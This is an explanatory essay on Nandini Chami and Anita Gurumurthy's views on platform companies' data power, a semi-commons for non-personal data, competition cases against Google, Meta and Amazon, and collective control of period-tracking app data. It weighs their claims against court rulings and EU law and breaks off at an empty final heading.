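# Nandini Chami on data, development and AI policy

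## Who Nandini Chami is, and what she argues about platform companies

Nandini Chami is a researcher and policy advocate who works on digital rights, economic development and women's rights. She is deputy director of IT for Change, a research and advocacy organisation in Bengaluru, India. With its executive director, Anita Gurumurthy, she argues that control of data is a question of economic power and development as well as privacy.

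Chami took a master's degree in urban and rural community development at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences in Mumbai, and her work has stayed close to that field. According to IT for Change's *ITfC Leadership Team*, she helps Prakriye, the organisation's field centre, run education programmes for rural adolescent girls and train women's rights groups to use digital tools. Her earlier projects include a study of marginalised women in local government in India, Brazil and South Africa. IT for Change's *Nandini Chami Curriculum Vitae* (2018) lists eighteen key publications, fifteen of them written with Gurumurthy, so most of the views below belong to both.

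IT for Change also works on schooling and on the safety of adolescent girls. Platform.coop notes that it has special consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council. Gurumurthy, a founding member of IT for Change, sits on a UN working group on data governance.

Much of the argument relies on four terms. A *platform company* runs the digital system through which others trade, work or communicate, and collects data on what they do there. *Misrecognition* means being excluded or harmed because of one's identity, and *maldistribution* means receiving an unfair share of resources. The philosopher Nancy Fraser paired these two terms, which is useful because a remedy for one can leave the other alone. For example, a ride-hailing firm that starts to welcome women drivers may still keep too much of the fare. *Equality of autonomy*, a phrase taken from the economist Amartya Sen, means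 that the ability and resources to choose one's life course are spread evenly across society. By that standard, a cheap, convenient service can still do harm if the people who depend on it lose their say over how they earn a living.

### How data turns into market power

In *The Intelligent Corporation*, Gurumurthy and Chami (2020) argue that firms built on data hold a kind of power that industrial corporations lacked. The essay appeared that January in *State of Power 2020*, a Transnational Institute collection by Bakan, Gurumurthy and colleagues.

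A platform connects buyers, sellers, advertisers, workers and machines, and every interaction among them produces data. The firm's algorithms use the data to match, rank and price better, which draws in more users, who produce more data. This loop combines two effects. The first is Metcalfe's law, the rule of thumb that a network's value comes from the number of its connections. A network of *n* users can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so growth from 10 users to 20 takes the possible pairs from 45 to 190. The second is what IBM has called Watson's law, the advantage a firm gains by using computing to out-learn everybody else.

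Gurumurthy and Chami call the resulting lead an "intelligence premium" and, in other work, "intelligence capital". Both terms refer to the economic advantage a firm gets from the insights it draws from data. To protect this advantage, they argue, platform companies treat their members' data as their own property, squeeze out rivals, and expand into neighbouring lines of business. Amazon, for example, expanded from books to general retail, then to logistics and cloud computing.

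Whether the loop ends in monopoly depends on how quickly the returns to data fall off, which the essay doesn't address. The millionth search for tomorrow's weather does almost nothing to improve a search engine. A newcomer with modest data can catch up if the gains flatten out early, but not if more data keeps improving results for rare queries and odd local conditions. The rate probably differs from one market to the next, but the essay treats all markets alike.

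### Four changes in corporate power

Gurumurthy and Chami first argue that platform companies have moved from dominating the market to becoming the market. Uber's routing software makes a taxi driver's knowledge of the neighbourhood worthless, and the firm that owns the software sets the terms for everyone. Many such firms also sell on the marketplace they run, and Amazon's private labels are the clearest case. Suppose a small firm sells a phone stand through Amazon. Amazon can see how many it sells and at what price, and can then bring out its own stand for less. Supermarkets have sold own-brand goods for decades, but a supermarket usually buys its stock and bears the loss if nobody wants it. On Amazon, the small seller takes the risk of testing demand, and Amazon can use the results. Gurumurthy and Chami call this "appropriation", a term they take from Lina Khan, the competition scholar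 who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Their Indian examples include reports that Uber and Ola favoured cabs they owned or leased over those of partner drivers, and accusations that food-delivery apps favoured their own kitchens over partner restaurants.

Next comes "freedom from labour". The authors quote a comparison from *The Economist*. In 1990 Detroit's three largest carmakers had revenues of $250 billion and 1.2 million employees; in 2014 the three largest Silicon Valley companies had revenues of $247 billion and 137,000 employees. That is nearly nine times the revenue per employee, or about five times after inflation. But headcounts leave out contractors, and the authors' own main example is Uber, whose drivers take out loans for their cars and in most places do not count as employees. Uber has shed an employer's obligations. It still needs the drivers. (The essay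 also contains forecasts of job losses from AI, which are a separate matter.)

The third change is the enclosure of time and space, which is compared to the fencing of common land. Platform companies take data from everyday life and make it a factor of production. Data enclosure means keeping data that many people generated under one holder's exclusive control. In Kenya, the telecoms operator Safaricom was piloting Digifarm, a service for smallholders. Gurumurthy and Chami read it as an attempt to capture data on farming practices and credit behaviour in order to sell financial services. They describe Safaricom's motive but do not measure what the farmers gained or lost, so the example illustrates their claim more than it supports it.

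They use "deep corporate" to mean private firms that work their way into the functions of the state. In 2012 South Africa's social security agency hired a payments company to distribute welfare grants. The company had recipients' banking details and began deducting money from their accounts for loans and financial services sold by its sister firms. When the state considered punishing it, the authors write, the company threatened to leave and take the whole database.

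Later events both support and weaken their argument. South Africa's Constitutional Court had found the award of the contract invalid in 2013, but let the contract run so that people would still get their grants. In 2017, with no replacement ready, the court extended it for another year, on condition that the company use recipients' data only for paying grants. The Post Office took over in 2018. The dependence was real and lasted for years after the first ruling, but public law did end it. The company was an ordinary contractor, with no network of users to lock in. Its hold came from a badly drawn contract, which a government can avoid without a new theory of data. The essay's other example, a Chinese social credit system in which scores decide citizens' access to benefits, has held up less well, because local pilots existed but no nationwide score of that kind came about.

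### The figures

Gurumurthy and Chami report a forecast that platform companies would mediate over 30% of global economic activity by 2025, but name no source. The number matches a 2017 projection by the consultancy McKinsey that "digital ecosystems" could account for more than 30% of global corporate revenue by 2025, which is a different and looser quantity. That year has passed, but there are no official worldwide statistics on platform-mediated activity to check the forecast against, so it is best treated as a guess about direction.

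Their figure for geography is better supported. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported in 2019 that platforms in the United States and China held 90% of the market value of the world's 70 largest, against 1% for Africa and Latin America together. Its 2021 edition put the US and Chinese share at almost 90%. Market value reflects what investors expect to earn and little of what users gain, so the split is evidence about who owns platforms, which still matters a good deal to an argument about development. *Unskewing the Data Value Chain* (Gurumurthy, Chami and colleagues, 2020), a working paper funded by the Omidyar Network, adds from UNCTAD's 2019 report that the two countries had 75% of the cloud computing market. UNCTAD found in 2022 that sales of the 100 largest digital multinationals had grown five times faster over five years than those of the 100 largest traditional ones.

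The essay cites UNCTAD figures showing that Amazon's profits-to-sales ratio rose from 10% in 2005 to 23% in 2015. But Amazon's 2015 accounts show operating income of about 2% of sales, so the UNCTAD ratio must use a much broader definition of profit.

### The regulation they want

The essay adopts the programme of the Digital Justice Manifesto, which the Just Net Coalition, a network of digital rights, trade, feminist, environmental and labour groups, released in November 2019. The programme calls for people and communities to have economic rights in the data that comes from them. The authors develop this idea elsewhere as a semi-commons, in which data holders may use what they collect but may not exclude all others. The programme also calls for rules, from local to global, that leave room for co-operatives and public platforms.

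The remaining demand is to treat critical platforms as public utilities, but the essay's two editions differ on what that involves. In the online edition, the authors want to take this infrastructure back from private hands, which would mean nationalisation. In the print edition, they ask only that it be governed as a utility. That is a demand for regulation, since a utility such as an electricity company can stay private.

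Enforcement across borders is the harder problem. When Uber's South African arm faced claims under labour law, it replied that its drivers worked for the parent company in the Netherlands. The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, issued by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, address this sort of evasion. Governments that sign up must set up offices, called National Contact Points, to hear complaints against firms at home and abroad. Fifty countries had adopted the 2011 text. In August 2022, IT for Change (2022) argued that this text offered little on data. Its competition and employment chapters did not cover the use of sellers' data against them or the management of workers by algorithm, and on digital rights it recommended little more than that firms promote "Internet Freedom". Some contact points had also rejected complaints about surveillance tools sold to foreign governments,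 on the grounds that the exports had been authorised.

IT for Change's deeper objection was to the OECD writing the rules. In 2011 the OECD could draw on UN principles on business and human rights that governments everywhere accepted. No such global agreement exists for digital technology, so an OECD standard would in practice spread the preferences of the United States and Europe. IT for Change therefore wanted a UN process first, one that included the most marginalised groups and did not give technology companies an equal say.

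OECD governments revised the Guidelines in June 2023. Under the revision, firms should check for harm in how they develop, finance, sell and use technology, including how they gather and use data. This addresses much of the complaint about what the Guidelines say, but not the complaint about who wrote them. The Guidelines are also still recommendations, so a contact point can mediate and publish its findings but cannot fine anyone.

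Gurumurthy and Chami back the campaign for a binding UN treaty on the human rights obligations of transnational corporations, which governments have been negotiating since the mid-2010s. They argue briefly that firms operate across borders and can shift liability from one country to another, while their duties stop at each border. They conceded "near-insurmountable odds" in 2020, and in 2022 IT for Change described the talks as at an impasse. Neither text explains which clauses would deal with data.

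### Is competition law enough?

On the rival view, platforms make it easier to find a buyer, a driver or a fact, and they let small sellers reach customers they could never have afforded to advertise to. Practices that look sinister in the essay are often the source of these benefits. For example, when a platform's own-brand product undercuts other sellers, shoppers pay less. Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India makes the legal version of this argument in *Assessing the Nine Anticompetitive Practices Under the Draft Digital Competition Bill* (2025). Bhandari reviews the practices that India proposed to restrict and finds that many can help competition, which is why courts usually judge them case by case. Where a firm does abuse its position, an authority can investigate, prove harm and order a remedy. The industry group CCIA, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, defends India's existing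 law on these grounds. In *India's Digital Competition Bill* (2026), it warns that rules fixed in advance punish firms for being large and deter investment.

Gurumurthy and Chami could accept all of this about prices and still object, since low prices do not give sellers or drivers autonomy. But they also claim that existing law cannot keep up with these firms, and evidence can test that claim. When their essay appeared, US authorities were investigating Google, Amazon and Facebook.

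The case against Google has gone furthest. The Justice Department sued over search in October 2020, and in August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google handled about 90% of US search queries, according to the department. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with certain rivals. The order lasts six years and excludes advertising data, Fortune (2025) reported. Mehta let Google keep its Chrome browser, and Google may still pay for default placement, for which Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

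A second case, over advertising technology, followed the same course. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google in April 2025 but declined to break up its ads business in September 2026, according to Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026). In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that both judges identified the illegal means Google used and then let Google keep them. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs on the government's side, but his complaint is hard to dismiss. The search case is not over, because both sides have appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits" never breaks the law, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the suit began.

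The data-sharing order matters most for Gurumurthy and Chami's theory. A court applying a nineteenth-century statute treated control of data as part of what keeps a monopoly in place, and ordered the monopolist to share data. That is more than a reader of the essay would expect from competition law. But the order gives the data only to competitors, with no claim for the people whose searches produced it or for any country outside the United States. UNCTAD's 90% figure would hardly change if five American search engines replaced one. Competition law is designed to create rivals, and even when it works, it does little to determine who shares in the value of data.

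Facebook's case went the other way. The FTC sued over the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that it had not shown that Meta, Facebook's parent, holds a monopoly now, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed. Meta argues, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, so a market for "personal social networking" no longer describes what it does. One can read this as a failure of the law, because regulators allowed the purchases and then looked for the harm a decade later. It also counts against the essay, in which Gurumurthy and Chami wrote that a platform's ecosystem has room for only one winner. TikTok broke into Facebook's ecosystem with far less data on Facebook's users than Facebook had.

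Amazon has yet to face its main US trial. According to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, the parties are disputing whether to keep a start date in late March 2027. The FTC alleges, among other things, that Amazon penalises sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, which is separate from the private-label complaint. On the private-label complaint, the European Commission investigated Amazon's use of independent sellers' data and, in December 2022, accepted binding commitments from Amazon to stop using their non-public data for its own retail business. So ordinary competition law did address the essay's central example, though only in Europe and without a finding that Amazon had broken the law.

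Merger control has a poorer record. Gurumurthy and colleagues report that when the ride-hailing firm Grab took over Uber's business in Indonesia, the competition authority did not consider the data that came with it, and they find similar omissions in India. A merger review is the one point at which an authority can stop two stores of data from combining. Undoing a deal later is very difficult, as the FTC has found with Meta.

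The slowness of case-by-case enforcement is the best argument for setting rules in advance. The EU's Digital Markets Act has imposed fixed duties on the largest platforms since March 2024, including a ban on using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. The Commission issued its first fines under the Act, against Apple and Meta, in April 2025, which was quick compared with the Google cases. CCIA replies that the Act has delayed new features and done little to open markets to rivals. CCIA is an interested party, but the fines don't show that markets have opened, and there is still little evidence on whether they have.

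India may follow. In 2024, a government committee proposed a Digital Competition Bill that would impose duties on platforms above certain turnover and user thresholds. The government shelved it after firms, including Indian ones, objected, and then commissioned a market study. Nayyar (2026), in *The Case for Digital Competition Law in India*, wants the bill revived to deal with large firms' hold on the AI supply chain. A new draft could come as early as this month. According to CCIA, the study is testing a turnover threshold of up to ₹50,000 crore (about $6 billion), compared with ₹4,000 crore in the 2024 draft, and a user threshold of up to 500 million, compared with 10 million. CCIA objects that this would single out American firms, and cites press reports that the aim is to spare Indian platforms such as Zomato, Swiggy and Ola. If the reports are right, the law would cover Amazon and Google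 but leave out Ola and the food-delivery apps, whose partner drivers and restaurants Gurumurthy and Chami use as their Indian examples.

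## Who should have rights over data: the semi-commons proposal

Competition law can make a monopolist share data with rivals, but it gives the people the data describes no claim to it. In *Governing the Resource of Data*, a working paper for a network of Indian think tanks, Gurumurthy and Chami (2021) propose giving these people a claim by treating data as a semi-commons, which holders may use but not monopolise. The legal scholar Henry Smith used the term in 2000 for medieval open fields, where each farmer grew grain on private strips and the whole village grazed its animals across them after the harvest.

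Most of the dispute is about non-personal data, which nobody can tie to an identifiable person. Some of it, like soil readings, was never about people. The rest is personal data that a firm has anonymised, which privacy law mostly no longer covers.

### The rival approaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their own personal data. They can see it, withdraw consent to its use and move it to another service. A person can enforce these rights without anyone else's agreement, and nobody has to decide who speaks for a group.

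Gurumurthy and Chami (2021), in *Governing the abstract object of data*, object that this approach hands non-personal data to the firms that process it, as their private property. That overstates the law, since no EU statute gave firms general ownership of such data, though a firm that controls the servers hardly needs legal ownership. Singh and Gurumurthy (2021), in *Economic Governance of Data*, add an economic argument. One person's record adds almost nothing to a large dataset, so it sells for almost nothing and the seller feels no loss, but the group can lose a lot. Suppose a grain buyer pays a third of a district's farmers a few rupees each for their harvest records. The buyer can now estimate how badly any farmer there needs a quick sale, including those who sold no records. Giving those farmers more choice over their own data doesn't help, because the harm comes from other people's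 choices. This seems to be the best argument for collective rights, and one can accept it without sharing the authors' view of platform companies.

Data stewardship tries to solve the problem by having people pool their data and set up a body to decide who may use it, on what terms and for whose benefit. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, looks at trusts, co-operatives, unions and groups run partly by software, all of which build on individual rights and aim to return the gains to members. Drivers who pool their trip records, for example, can work out what the job really pays per hour.

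Gurumurthy and Chami reply that most such schemes leave the unequal ownership of data as it was. In *Who should govern our data?*, a summary of the working paper, Cherian writes that the schemes also need advanced infrastructure that most countries in the Global South lack. Singh and Gurumurthy object, more practically, that a platform can refuse to deal with a co-operative that has no legal right to the data. Europe's experience partly supports their objection. The EU began regulating data intermediaries under a 2022 law, and the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites an evaluation which found the rules too strict for providers to find a sustainable financial model. The draft would make the regime voluntary. But that finding is about the rules, and it doesn't show that a collective right would have rescued the intermediaries.

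Others would treat data like a shared natural resource. Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in economics for showing that communities can manage forests, fisheries and irrigation without private owners or state control. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz (2021), in *Embedding European values in data governance*, apply her framework to data and argue that public data commons would both protect rights and increase sharing. Gurumurthy and Chami like the principle but doubt that it transfers to data. The community around a forest is usually a nearby village, but a ride-hailing firm's records concern its passengers, its drivers, the people who live along the route and the city's planners, and it is unclear which of them make up the community or who should represent it.

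### Community rights and India's plan

Gurumurthy had herself made a version of the natural-resource case a few months earlier, in a draft written with Parminder Jeet Singh, then a colleague at IT for Change. The draft builds on the work of an Indian government committee on non-personal data, of which Singh was a member. The committee assumed that a community has a right to its data. Singh and Gurumurthy support this with precedents such as India's Forest Rights Act and the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources. They draw five principles from these precedents: a community's right over resources associated with it, its informed consent to their use, a share of the benefits, transparent records, and a part in governance. Firms that collect data would keep a *usufruct*, the right to use a resource and profit from it without diminishing it for others.

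Under the committee's plan, a trustee acting for a community would propose a "high-value dataset". If a new regulator approved it, every firm collecting the relevant data would have to contribute, and any entity registered in India could apply to use the dataset. Data on a firm's internal processes would stay private.

Singh and Gurumurthy argue that firms should be required to share even data their rivals could collect themselves, because collecting it twice is wasteful. A second company could measure traffic speeds on the roads Uber already covers, but society would pay twice for the same information, as it would for a second set of power lines.

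They admit that a community's boundaries are often vague and would settle them by legal fiction. The law would treat a city's residents as the community for ride-hailing data because that produces a workable system. This is tolerable for traffic speeds but harder to accept when members want opposite things, as landlords and tenant farmers might with data on crop yields. Fia and van Maanen, in *Through thick and thin*, find the same weakness across the field, where many proposals rely on the idea of community but few examine what it means.

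The semi-commons largely avoids the problem by giving access to particular kinds of applicant, so nobody has to define a community first. But this also means that no community gets to decide anything. *Data commons* (Van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia, 2024) defines data commons as communities that govern data together and sustainably. By that definition, the proposal is closer to a set of access rules than to a commons.

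India has not followed the committee's recommendations. In 2021, a parliamentary committee proposed including non-personal data in the pending data protection bill, but the government withdrew the bill in August 2022. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers only personal data. A 2022 draft policy encouraged firms to share non-personal data voluntarily. Singh and Gurumurthy had argued that voluntary sharing would leave the largest stores of data closed.

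### How the semi-commons would work

Gurumurthy and Chami divide data into three layers. The physical layer is the equipment, such as a smart meter or a server. The syntactic layer is the machine-readable dataset, such as the meter's table of times and kilowatt-hours. The semantic layer is the information that the dataset encodes, such as the fact that a household gets up at six. Their central claim is that owning the equipment and the dataset should not give anyone exclusive rights over the information.

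Two legal entitlements follow. The holder has a non-exclusive right to use the raw data it collected, including for profit. Others have a right of access under conditions that depend on who is asking. The authors call the goal "distributive integrity", as opposed to maldistribution, so it means roughly a data economy whose basic rules spread access and benefits fairly, without relying on later correction.

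They mention smart-home energy data as an example of how harmless-looking readings can expose a household. Applied to a company that sells smart thermostats, their access rules would work out roughly like this:

| Who | What they may have | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | The raw data it collected | It may not exclude others with a right of access |
| The household | Its own personal data, and non-personal data | It is the subject of the data |
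| A public agency, such as a grid planner | Raw non-personal data and anonymised aggregates | Specific legislation must back the request, for a legitimate public function |
| Another firm, such as an insulation company | Raw non-personal data and anonymised aggregates | It must meet terms that fit the country's economic and social policy |

The proposal calls the public agency's entitlement "authority access". The grid planner could ask for hourly demand by district, but not for one family's readings, which remain personal data. The insulation company could learn which neighbourhoods lose heat fastest, but would need a household's permission to learn more.

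The table leaves a lot to later legislation, including who pays for preparing the data and who hears an appeal when the manufacturer refuses. *Governing Smart Data in the Public Interest*, by Scassa and Vilain, describes a different approach in Ontario, which put electricity meter readings under a central body, the Smart Metering Entity, that manages the data and protects consumers' privacy. Access rules are easier to enforce on one central holder than on dozens of manufacturers, but centralizing also gathers in one place the data that thieves or police might want.

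### The EU Data Act

European law now covers much of this example. The Data Act, adopted in 2023 and applicable since 12 September 2025, lets users of a connected device obtain the data it generates and have it sent to another firm. The Act gives access without creating ownership, so it is much closer to the semi-commons than the EU law that Gurumurthy and Chami criticised in 2021. It also bars the largest platforms from receiving data this way, which addresses the worry that Google and Amazon would benefit most from compulsory sharing. India's committee proposed no such bar, so a large foreign company could request data through a subsidiary registered in India.

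The main difference is that under the Data Act the household has to start the process. The insulation company cannot ask the manufacturer for neighbourhood averages. Public bodies can ask for data directly in cases of "exceptional need", which is effectively authority access. In the Act as adopted, such cases included a body lacking non-personal data for a specific task set out in law, once it had tried other sources.

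The Data Act's access rights may not last in their current form. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the package would limit public bodies' access almost entirely to public emergencies. It would also let firms refuse a request if there is a high risk that trade secrets will leak to companies in, or controlled from, countries with weaker legal protection. A firm could refuse a request from an Indian software company acting for a European household on that ground.

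Singh and Gurumurthy had tried to answer the trade-secret defence in advance. They note that firms say rivals are free to collect the same data, and argue that a fact anyone can collect is not a secret. This is probably wrong in law, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property also protects a body of information whose parts are public, as long as the assembled whole is not readily accessible.

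The outcome is undecided. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), one European Parliament committee's draft opinion would delete the new ground for refusal, and another's would restrict it. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 and that Parliament should settle its own in February.

### Would firms still collect data they must share?

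The standard argument for exclusive rights is that collecting data costs money, and a firm that has to share the data with its rivals will collect less. Singh and Gurumurthy reply that most data is a by-product of a service the firm would run anyway, and that sharing a copy doesn't stop the firm from using its own. If a firm has invested specifically in collecting data, for example through weather stations or satellites, they would reimburse it or let it charge a regulated price, as electricity generators do.

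Their best evidence is the EU's 1996 Database Directive, which created an exclusive right over databases to encourage firms to build them. In 2005 the Commission reviewed the directive and found no proven effect on production, while the American database industry had grown without any such right. Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data* (2021) goes further and treats the right as another obstacle to using data.

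But that evidence only shows that firms don't need a *legal* monopoly. American database companies could still keep their data behind a password, and compulsory sharing would remove that protection too. The by-product argument also fails for some products. A company that sells a thermostat below cost, expecting to recover the loss through the data, would have to raise its price or stop selling it. The Data Act is a closer test, but it is too new to show much.

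### Does anonymisation hold?

Gurumurthy and Chami criticise European law for assuming that non-personal data carries no privacy risk. Energy data is a good example of that risk, as Sibley shows in *Centralizing Energy Consumption Data in a State Data Hub*. A meter that reports every fifteen minutes produces over 35,000 readings a year, which together give an intimate picture of life in the home. Yet the semi-commons opens up aggregate data only if the anonymisation is irreversible, so it depends on a safeguard that Gurumurthy and Chami have good reason to distrust.

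Averages can also leak private information. Suppose the manufacturer publishes a street's average daily use as 15 kWh across 20 homes, then publishes it again with one home removed, as 14.5 kWh across 19. The totals are 300 and 275.5 kWh, so the missing home used 24.5 kWh. Records of individuals carry more risk. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone-location data on 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Statisticians can reduce the risk by adding random noise or limiting repeated queries, with some loss of accuracy, but detailed data will rarely meet the "irreversible" standard.

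The community-rights version has a partial answer. Singh and Gurumurthy support asking people before anonymising their data. Under the committee's plan, a non-profit could also complain of harm to a group even if nobody had been identified. This right to complain would help the farmers in the grain example, and adding it would strengthen the semi-commons proposal.

EU governments are still debating what counts as personal data. The European Commission wanted to exempt some pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, from the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states have kept the existing definition of personal data but want new standards for pseudonymisation.

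### Does state access invite surveillance?

As a safeguard, a specific law must back each request by an authority for access to data. Singh and Gurumurthy reject simply letting the state take data by compulsory purchase, because this would give it complete control. They want government bodies to hold data in trust for the community, with decisions made as locally as possible. They also concede that India's committee said too little about checks and balances.

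The strength of a legal safeguard depends on the legislature that writes it. India's 2023 Act lets the central government exempt the state bodies it chooses from the entire law, on grounds such as public order. Energy data would interest the police. In 2018 a US federal appeals court held that a city's collection of smart-meter readings every fifteen minutes was a search under the Constitution. The court found the search reasonable because the city was not looking for crimes, but warned that its conclusion could change if the police had easier access to the data. Giving agencies only aggregate data removes much of this danger, provided the anonymisation works.

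Gurumurthy and Chami point to Barcelona as a better model of public data infrastructure. Residents there could use cryptographic tools to contribute data to a city commons on their own terms, and local firms and co-operatives could use that data. *A new data deal*, by Monge, Barns and colleagues, examines how the city turned away from courting commercial platforms. One of the co-authors, Francesca Bria, had been the city's chief technology officer. The example shows that a public body can run such a system with consent, but it is weak evidence for authority access, where the data holder has no choice.

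### Derived data

The proposal is weakest on what firms make from raw data. Gurumurthy and Chami acknowledge that derived data and intelligence need further work, and that dealing with them will take a "whole-of-economy approach" and an international framework. This is a large gap because, by their own account, intelligence capital makes platform companies powerful. The thermostat company would have to share its readings but could keep the model it trained on them. The Data Act has about the same limit, since it excludes information that a firm has inferred through further investment.

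Access to raw data would still help a rival that can train its own model. But training takes computing power and engineers. The authors objected to stewardship on the grounds that most of the Global South lacks the infrastructure, and that objection applies equally to the semi-commons.

The three layers also don't show where raw data ends. For example, a home's readings in some sense already contain the fact that it stands empty on weekday afternoons, but it may take a model to find it. If such facts belong to the semantic layer, nobody may monopolise them and the right of access is very valuable, but if they count as derived intelligence, the company keeps most of what makes the data valuable.

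## Feminist digital justice: individual or collective control of data

Period-tracking apps record when a woman bleeds, when she has sex and which contraception she uses. *Beyond data bodies* (Gurumurthy and Chami, 2022) uses these apps to examine a disagreement among feminists about who should control such data. Anja Kovacs and her colleagues at the Internet Democracy Project, a research group in New Delhi, think that data about a body deserves the same protection as the body itself. Gurumurthy and Chami agree, but argue that individual rights are not enough, because a firm can learn about a woman from data that other people gave it.

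### Data as part of the body

Kovacs starts from how people describe the harm. According to the Internet Democracy Project's *Towards an embodied approach to data*, people whose sexual images are shared without consent describe a violation of the body, much like sexual assault. They rarely talk about a breach of data protection. In an interview for Responsible Data's *Building an embodied approach to data* (2022), Kovacs gave another example, the fear among American women that their data could be used to stop them getting an abortion.

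The law already prohibits trade in some things about the body. Kovacs and Ranganathan (2019) point out in *Data sovereignty, of whom?* that nobody in India can sell herself into slavery, even willingly. They think describing data as a resource, like coal or radio spectrum, hides its connection to people and makes it seem natural for companies and governments to take it.

Kovacs and Jain (2021), in *Informed Consent*, apply feminist writing on sexual consent to data, as Peña and Varon (2019) had done in *Consent to Our Data Bodies*. Kovacs and Jain argue that consent should be active, specific, ongoing and free of pressure, and that both sides should be able to negotiate the terms. Under this standard, a user of a period app could enter her dates, refuse questions about her sex life, and still keep the service. The company could not rewrite its privacy policy and tell her to accept it or leave.

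They would also go well beyond the consent boxes of most data protection law by making some practices illegal whatever the user had agreed to. Companies and governments could no longer sell people's data, raw or aggregated. They could profit from analysing data that the service doesn't need only if a public debate had led to a law allowing it.

### What period-tracking apps do with data

*Beyond data bodies* relies on *Data Subjects in the Femtech Matrix*, an IT for Change study with Chami as lead author. Chami, Bharati and colleagues (2021) read the privacy policies of four apps popular in the Global South: Clue (Germany), Flo and MyFLO (United States), and Period Tracker (British Virgin Islands). They also interviewed nine feminist digital rights activists and two developers of open-source trackers.

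The policies asked for blanket consent to loosely described data collection. Under MyFLO's policy, the "only recourse" for users who disliked its practices was not to use the app. Flo reserved the right to share anonymised data with partners, which had included the drug companies Bayer and Myovant. Clue did better by listing the third parties that received data and letting users opt out of research by email. But nearly all its research partners were in the United States and Europe, and it didn't explain how it chose them. The apps also disclaimed liability for their health advice, so a woman who became pregnant after a wrong prediction would have had little recourse.

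A privacy policy shows what a company has reserved the right to do, which may differ from what it does. The team did not test what data left the phone, and it interviewed no ordinary users, who might have thought the apps worth the data they gave up. Chami and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that the GDPR would not protect someone outside Europe who used a European app. The GDPR binds companies established in the EU wherever their users live, so Clue owes an Indian user the same duties as a German one. Their argument would be stronger if it said instead that a user in Bengaluru would have a hard time enforcing those duties.

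In January 2021 Flo settled FTC charges that it had shared users' health information with Facebook, Google and others after promising to keep it private. In August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had broken California privacy law by collecting data from Flo's users.

The campaign group Privacy International tested the data traffic of Maya, an Indian app that was not among the four. Gurumurthy and Chami report that Maya notified Facebook whenever a user opened the app, and that it began sending data before she had agreed to the privacy policy. The data went through ready-made Facebook software that developers build into their apps for analytics and advertising. After Privacy International published the finding in 2019, Maya's developer removed some of that software.

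IT for Change has since overstated this finding. Chami and colleagues, and a later essay on abortion by Tiwari, Bali and colleagues in *Beyond Data Bodies*, both state that Facebook "struck a deal" with Maya for sensitive information. Traffic analysis can show that data moved, but not that the two companies negotiated. Maya's developer may simply have left a default setting on, which is arguably more worrying, because any small developer could leak intimate data the same way.

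### Why opting out is not enough

Better consent rules would have stopped Maya. In reply, Gurumurthy and Chami point to people such rules don't cover, like the farmers in the grain example who sold no records.

Suppose a retailer gets fertility data on some of its customers and notices a buying pattern common in early pregnancy. If 2% of its women customers are pregnant, and 60% of them show the pattern compared with 3% of the others, a woman who shows it has a 29% chance of being pregnant. The retailer can target her even if she has never installed a period app, although roughly seven in ten of the women it targets this way will not be pregnant. To prevent the guess, she would have to hide her shopping as well as avoid the app.

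Chami and colleagues quote economists who made this argument about Google's purchase of Fitbit, the maker of fitness trackers. The economists warned that health data from some Fitbit users would let Google predict the health of billions of people who had never worn a Fitbit.

Gurumurthy and Chami consider another feminist remedy, making data reflect more kinds of people and experience. They think this addresses misrecognition but can leave maldistribution unchanged. Their example is Singles' Day, a shopping festival run by the Chinese firm Alibaba, which offers an alternative to Valentine's Day and its ideas about couples but also gives Alibaba a new group of consumers to study. Period apps raise the same problem. Many assume the user is a heterosexual woman managing her fertility. Adding options for lesbian and transgender users would correct a real fault, but the app could go on selling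 everybody's data. Gurumurthy and Chami had already criticised such apps in *A feminist action framework on development and digital technologies*, where they insisted that gender justice and economic justice belong together.

They conclude that control must be collective, with people deciding together what pooled data is for as well as having individual rights to privacy and dignity. But this doesn't follow from the argument about inference, which shows only that individual consent is insufficient. Banning particular uses would also help. When the European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit in December 2020, it barred Google for ten years from using Europeans' Fitbit health data for advertising, and users didn't have to form a community or hold a vote to get that protection.

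The two positions are also closer than the working paper suggests. Gurumurthy and Chami warn against "possessive individualism", the idea that a person is the owner of herself and owes society nothing. Kovacs and Jain don't hold that view. They base consent on *relational autonomy*, meaning that how freely a person can choose depends on her relationships and on who has power in them. Kovacs and Ranganathan had already made the argument about inference in 2019.

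Their main disagreement is over whether pooled data is worth having. Kovacs sees treating data as a resource as the root of the problem. Gurumurthy and Chami see data as social knowledge that companies have enclosed and the public should reclaim. Endometriosis, which doctors often take years to diagnose, is a good reason to want a large pool of menstrual data. This supports Gurumurthy and Chami's position, provided someone trustworthy runs the pool.

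### What they propose for health data

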